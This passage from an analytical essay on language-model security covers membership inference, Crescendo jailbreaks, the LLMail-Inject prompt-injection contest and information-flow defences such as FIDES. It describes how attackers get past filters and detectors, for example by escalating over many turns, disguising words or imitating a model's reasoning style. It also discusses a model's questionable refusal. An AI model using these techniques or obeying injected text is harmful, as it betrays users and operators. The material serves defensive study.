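Differential privacy defines exactly what it protects and limits every possible attack, but refusing harmful requests has no comparable definition or bound. A definition would have to settle which answers are harmful, which can depend on who is asking and what they already know. *Position* (2025), which argues that research on attacks against language models is making no progress, describes the field's current problems as less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate than its older ones.

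*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) may come closest to offering a bound. It proposes limiting how much forbidden information an attacker can be expected to gain over a given number of exchanges with a model. To apply this limit, someone has to specify the harmful questions, decide which answers are forbidden and make assumptions about what attackers already believe. Differential privacy needs none of this because it treats every record alike, whatever it says. Treating records alike makes it possible to prove things about differential privacy, but it is also why Jane's illness can leak. Prompt injection is easier to deal with in this respect because information-flow control can enforce rules about where data may go without anyone defining harm.

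In practice the difference is smaller than the mathematics suggests. Lukas and colleagues used ε = 8, at which the bound allows an almost perfect membership attack, though the attack they ran did no better than guessing. Anyone who uses that setting is relying mostly on tests against known attacks, much as the developers of safety training do.

### How well the attacks work on large models

One objection to this comparison is that membership inference often barely works on large pretrained language models. *Excess Separability* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that much of the reported success came from how researchers built their test sets. For example, if all the training texts are older than the unseen ones, an attack can separate them by topic or date without learning anything from the model. In fairer tests, most attacks did little better than chance. One reason is that these models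 are trained on a huge amount of text, roughly once. Another is that unseen text often nearly duplicates something in the training data, which makes the two hard to tell apart.

Newer attacks work somewhat better. Chang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2024) introduced CAMIA in *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models*. It tracks how a model's uncertainty changes from one token to the next, because a confident prediction is stronger evidence of memorisation when the preceding text gives few clues. Brave, the browser company where several of the researchers worked, reports in *Membership Privacy Risks in LLMs* that CAMIA identified 32% of the scientific papers in one model's training data while wrongly flagging 1% of those outside it, compared with about 20% previously.

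On general web text, though, CAMIA performed close to chance. Chang and colleagues also ran a check that used only the words of each text, not the model. For scientific papers, the check had an AUC of 0.73, compared with at most 0.79 for CAMIA on the smallest model they tested. Much of the average signal therefore came from the test set. But the check identified none of the training papers at the 1% false-positive rate, so it doesn't explain CAMIA's success at that rate.

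Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, asked whether the attacks were too weak. Strong attacks compare the target with many reference models, some trained on the record and some not. This normally takes too much computation for language models, but they trained more than 4,000 models with up to a billion parameters. The attack did better than chance, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 under typical training conditions, in which a model sees each text once. When a model saw half as much text twice, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark with more carefully matched texts, reports a best AUC of 0.68 across several stages of training.

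An attack that correctly identifies training data may still not let anyone recover the text. Of the 1,000 texts that the attack of Hayes and colleagues flagged most confidently, 713 were in the training data. But an attacker would need about 230,000 tries to have a 90% chance of getting the model to reproduce even the easiest of these.

The objection is therefore mostly right about individual texts in pretraining data. It also weakens the claim that attackers need less and less knowledge, because Hayes and colleagues used 128 reference models, trained much like the target, in their main attacks. *Excess Separability* points out that weak signals can still add up over a large collection. Suppose an attack flags 52% of training texts and 48% of unseen ones, and a publisher runs it on 10,000 articles. The attack should flag about 5,200 if the model trained on all of them and about 4,800 if it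 trained on none. If the errors were independent, chance would typically shift the count by only about 50, so the publisher could easily tell the difference.

Fine-tuned models can be more vulnerable to membership inference. In the personal-information study, the attack that reached an AUC of 0.96 targeted a model fine-tuned on a fairly small dataset, where overfitting is much more likely. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own emails therefore has more reason to worry about these attacks than a developer that trains once on text from the web.

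## Designing systems on the assumption that attacks will succeed

In the Crescendo paper, Russinovich and colleagues recommend that designers, users and policymakers assume that current language models "will eventually be jailbroken", because people had published several jailbreaks for every new model shortly after its release. They add that this is no reason to avoid the models, as long as people understand their limits.

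"The Price of Intelligence", which Salem co-wrote, takes a similar position. ACM Queue published the article in December 2024, and Communications of the ACM republished it in September 2025. It treats jailbreaks, prompt injection and hallucination (confident false statements) as inherent in language models, though Communications of the ACM's summary calls the challenge surmountable. The two views are compatible because a company can make a product safe enough to use without removing the flaw in the model. The article recommends defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection so that the system doesn't depend on any single one.

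To design a product on the assumption that attacks will succeed, its builder has to work out what an attacker gains once the model has failed. If a pupil gets a rude limerick out of a school chatbot, the damage is small, and the school may reasonably accept the risk. An assistant that can read a company's mail and write to strangers could leak a contract. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives designers the rule of thumb that whatever an agent can do at a user's request, it can also do because of a prompt injection or its own mistake. Taking an ability away from the agent therefore reduces the risk even if the model's judgement stays the same.

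### Filters around a chatbot

For a chatbot that only produces text, the extra layers are mostly filters on its input and output. In the Crescendo paper's manual tests on Google's Gemini service, the attack succeeded on all ten tasks tried. An output filter was triggered on two of them, a drug recipe and a sex scene, but not on the other eight, which included articles denying climate change and attacking vaccines. Russinovich and colleagues note that misinformation is especially hard for filters to identify, and that an attacker can also disguise words by replacing letters with symbols.

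Crescendo poses a different problem for input filters, because each message looks harmless alone. Microsoft responded by applying its filters to the whole conversation. It reports, without giving figures, that this significantly weakened the attack even with the existing detectors unchanged. Microsoft also added what it calls an AI Watchdog, a separate AI system trained on examples of attacks. Because it is separate, the attacker's conversation is meant to influence it less than the chatbot.

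Russinovich and colleagues also suggest that filter developers should assume the model can produce any harmful text, without first looking for a jailbreak that makes it do so. Developers can then test an output filter by feeding it harmful text directly, which is quicker than attacking the model each time. The test also remains useful after a particular jailbreak stops working.

### Detectors in the LLMail-Inject contest

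An agent also needs protection from the material it reads. The LLMail-Inject contest tested several defences against people trying to beat them. Abdelnabi and colleagues ran it in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025, with 839 participants and 461,640 submissions. Each participant wrote an email to make a simulated assistant send an unauthorised message. To succeed, the email had to reach the model, get past the defences and trigger the right action with the right details. At the hardest level, it also had to make the assistant leak a profit forecast from another email.

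The organisers told participants how the defences worked, gave them feedback and set no penalty for failed attempts, so participants could adapt their attacks. But the organisers kept some details secret, such as the exact name of the email tool, and participants couldn't see the assistant's replies.

There were four defences, plus a combination of all of them. Spotlighting marks outside text so that the model can tell it from instructions. Prompt Shield, a Microsoft product, is a classifier that checks text for signs of injection. TaskTracker is the task-drift detector that Salem worked on in 2024. The fourth is a second language model acting as a judge. The table shows their results in the first phase. The middle column covers attacks on GPT-4o-mini at the level with the profit forecast, and the last column is an average over all levels, counting only teams that eventually succeeded.

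| Defence | Share of teams trying that beat it | Average tries before a team's first success |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shield | 60.0% | 89 |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% | not reported |
| TaskTracker | 44.0% | 159 |
| Judge model | 31.8% | 506 |
| All combined | 16.6% | not reported |

Less than 1% of first-phase submissions succeeded from start to finish, but more than half of the teams that tried to beat Spotlighting at this level eventually did. Microsoft had earlier reported that Spotlighting reduced the success rate of injections from over 20% to an undetectable level. The two results measure different things, but the contest is the better guide to what a persistent attacker can do because teams could keep trying until something worked.

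Layers helped partly because wording innocent enough to get past a detector was apparently less effective at controlling the model. About 19% of the emails that a detector caught got the model to use the email tool, compared with only about 4% of those that it missed.

The layers also missed many of the same attacks. Abdelnabi and colleagues later ran four detectors on 25,323 first-phase emails that had triggered the tool. Prompt Shield caught 60.4% of them, two versions of TaskTracker caught 76.1% and 88.1%, and the judge caught 99.4%. Together the four caught 99.8%, which is an excellent result, but they still missed about 50 emails. Multiplying their separate miss rates, as if the misses were independent, would have given an estimate of about two, roughly a thirtieth of the actual number.

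In the second phase, the organisers strengthened the defences, and nobody beat the full combination protecting GPT-4o-mini. The organisers changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show which change mattered, and a few weeks of failed attempts can't rule out a later success. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that determined adaptive attackers can get past most published defences, including many that had looked almost perfect in their developers' own tests.

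### Fixed rules for an agent

A detector has to recognise an attack, and some attacks look like ordinary work email. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that does not depend on recognising attacks. Information-flow control labels data by trust and secrecy, and enforces fixed rules about where the data may go.

Suppose an office worker asks an assistant to summarise the latest emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails comes from an attacker and contains an instruction to forward a private message to an outside address. The protection works in three steps:

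1. The software around the model labels the worker's request as trusted and the text of the emails as untrusted. It also records who may read each email.
2. Once the model has read the emails, the software treats everything the model writes as untrusted too, because it can't tell which parts of the emails influenced the model.
3. Before the assistant sends anything, an ordinary program checks the labels. The rule says that untrusted data may not influence the sending of an email, so the program blocks the attacker's message.

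The model's judgement plays no part in the last step, so a more persuasive email has no better chance of getting through.

A second rule covers secrecy. If a text draws on two sources, only people who may read both sources may read the result. In Microsoft's example, Alex's assistant reads an email from Priya with sales figures, and another from Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet. The permitted readers of a reply based on both emails are

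{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex},

so the assistant can't send it to Marco on its own. Nobody has attacked the assistant here, and the rule simply catches a mistake.

But the rule about untrusted data also blocks the worker's original request, since the assistant can't write the summary without reading the emails. Costa and colleagues built a system called FIDES to get around this. The main model sees only a placeholder instead of the text of the emails. It passes the placeholder to a second model, which has no tools, to summarize the emails. The summary comes back as another placeholder, which the main model sends to the manager. The main model chose the action and the recipient without reading any of the attacker's text, so the check allows the action. The attacker can still spoil the summary, for instance by getting the second model to leave it empty, but can't redirect it.

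Some tasks require the main model to learn something from the emails. If the worker says "add a meeting to my calendar if anyone has asked for one", the main model has to know whether anyone has asked. FIDES can restrict the second model's answer to yes or no. An attacker might be able to change that answer, but can't fit a new instruction into it. The designer then has to decide which actions may depend on an answer that an attacker might have changed.

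### What the rules cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with attacks hidden in the data. A simple agent using GPT-4o with no rules enforced carried out the attacker's goal 152 times. Hiding untrusted text, still without enforcing rules, reduced this to 21. Enforcing the rules reduced it to zero for both FIDES and the simple agent.

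The researchers got zero after labelling as untrusted every field that an AgentDojo attack could use, which required knowing in advance where attacks might come from. They also didn't count attacks that only altered the wording of an answer, or harmless actions that the rules allowed. The result shows that the rules work when the labels are right, but a company would have to get the labels right without a list of the attacks. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (May 2026) announced an experimental version of FIDES for developers. If a developer forgets to label a tool, that version treats the tool's output as trusted and public, which is the less safe default.

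The rules also make agents less useful. The table gives the share of tasks that an agent using GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking it. The averages are calculated from the four rows.

| Setting | Simple agent, no rules | Simple agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
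| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

FIDES recovers some of the performance lost to the rules, but an agent that completes half its tasks is much less useful than one that completes 84%. Part of the loss occurred because GPT-4o confused the placeholders. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, and its average lead over the simple agent with rules grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

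A better model can't recover all of the loss, because some tasks ask for exactly what the rules forbid. Many of the banking tasks, for example, tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. An agent that does this for a genuine bill will also do it for a forged one. Microsoft's version of FIDES can ask the user to approve the payment, but Microsoft warns that constant requests for approval make people less vigilant. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of agent defences, lists finding other ways to finish a blocked task as a separate line of research.

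Like differential privacy, flow control guarantees only what its definition covers. Costa and colleagues prove that their system can block direct flows of secret data, but someone who can see which actions the agent takes may still learn a little about that data. If an assistant books a lawyer whenever an email mentions a merger, an observer could infer a possible merger from the booking, even though no secret text has left the company. A stricter definition would prevent this, but the researchers consider it impractical because it would stop an agent that had read anything secret from doing almost anything outsiders might see.

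### Whether every model still gets jailbroken

The advice to assume failure generalizes from past attacks on models that are now old. The prediction that models will "eventually" be jailbroken is also hard to refute, since someone may still jailbreak a model that nobody has jailbroken yet. Still, the pattern has held in 2026. The automated campaign against Anthropic's models, for instance, found working attacks on all three models it tested, though on a small share of tasks.

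The year's most prominent case is much less clear. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. In statements collected on the blog of the software developer Simon Willison (2026), Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no details, but that the company understood the concern to be a jailbreak of Fable 5. Anthropic described the evidence as a narrow technique that found a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Access returned on 1 July, according to "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (Lawfare, October 2026).

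Katie Moussouris, who heads the security company Luta Security, read the government's report at Anthropic's request and said she was not paid. By her account, researchers gave Fable 5 code with known or deliberately planted flaws. The model refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it, and the researchers then turned the output into working tests through several manual steps. Moussouris called this the model "working as intended", because defenders need to find, fix and test flaws all the time.

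Whether this was a jailbreak depends on whether Fable 5 should have refused to fix the code. If repairing flawed code is a legitimate request, the researchers got nothing that safety training was supposed to withhold, and the refusal to review the code may even have been the real error. The episode is therefore poor evidence that every model gets jailbroken, but a more useful example of what happens when policymakers don't plan for jailbreaks. If one narrow jailbreak justifies withdrawing a model, and people find one for every model, no model can stay on the market for long.

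The advice also doesn't imply that attackers can get everything they want. A model can have many narrow weaknesses while most people still can't get its most dangerous knowledge from it. Willison notes that in June Anthropic still claimed nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Mythos, meaning one that works on almost any forbidden request.

Another reason to expect more failures, besides the track record, is that models can mistake a user's text for their own reasoning. Willison describes research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who found that models rely heavily on style to tell the two apart, so a user who imitates the style of a model's reasoning can sometimes fool it. When the researchers reworded the attacks to remove that style, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. They expect developers to keep patching injection attacks one by one until models can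 reliably tell who wrote what, which better training might eventually make possible.

### What better training can still do

Flow control cannot replace refusal when the user is the attacker. Costa and colleagues assume that the user's messages are trusted and treat replies to the user as harmless. If someone asks a chatbot for instructions for making a weapon, the answer goes only to that person, which the rules allow. Only safety training and content filters can prevent the chatbot from giving those instructions. For dangerous text, assuming that attacks will succeed means adding layers of protection around the model's refusals while still making the refusals as good as possible.

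Training also seems to help against prompt injection. Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks from the contest on models that participants had never targeted. The attacks succeeded 58.0% of the time against GPT-4o, 47.0% against GPT-5 mini and 22.8% against GPT-5 with extended reasoning. In another test, they had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks based on techniques from the contest. Of these, 90 worked against GPT-5.4-mini and 10 against GPT-5.2. They caution that the models differ in too many ways to credit any one kind of training. They also didn't refine the new attacks after seeing the results, so an adaptive attacker would probably do better.

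Meta SecAlign was trained specifically to resist injections, so it tests the effect of training more directly. Attacks on it succeeded less than 5% of the time on earlier benchmarks, but 32.0% of the time with the emails from the contest. Its training evidently carried over only in part to attacks written by people. Training on the contest's emails might close some of the gap. Abdelnabi and colleagues released the emails partly for that purpose, and they recommend putting all of a team's attacks in either the training set or the test set, so that near-copies don't end up in both.

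The value of lowering an attack's success rate depends on how much harm an attacker can do by repeating an attack that works. When Anthropic reported in 2025 that safeguards had raised Claude Opus 4's score for preventing injections from 71% to 89%, Willison replied that in application security even 99% "is a failing grade". This is a fair standard for an agent that can send money or private files, because an attacker who finds one email that works can send it to thousands of people. The 10 attacks that worked on GPT-5.2 would be enough to do this. Willison's standard is too strict for an assistant that can only suggest a restaurant, where going from 89% to 99% would prevent most of the remaining trouble without blocking any of the user's tasks.
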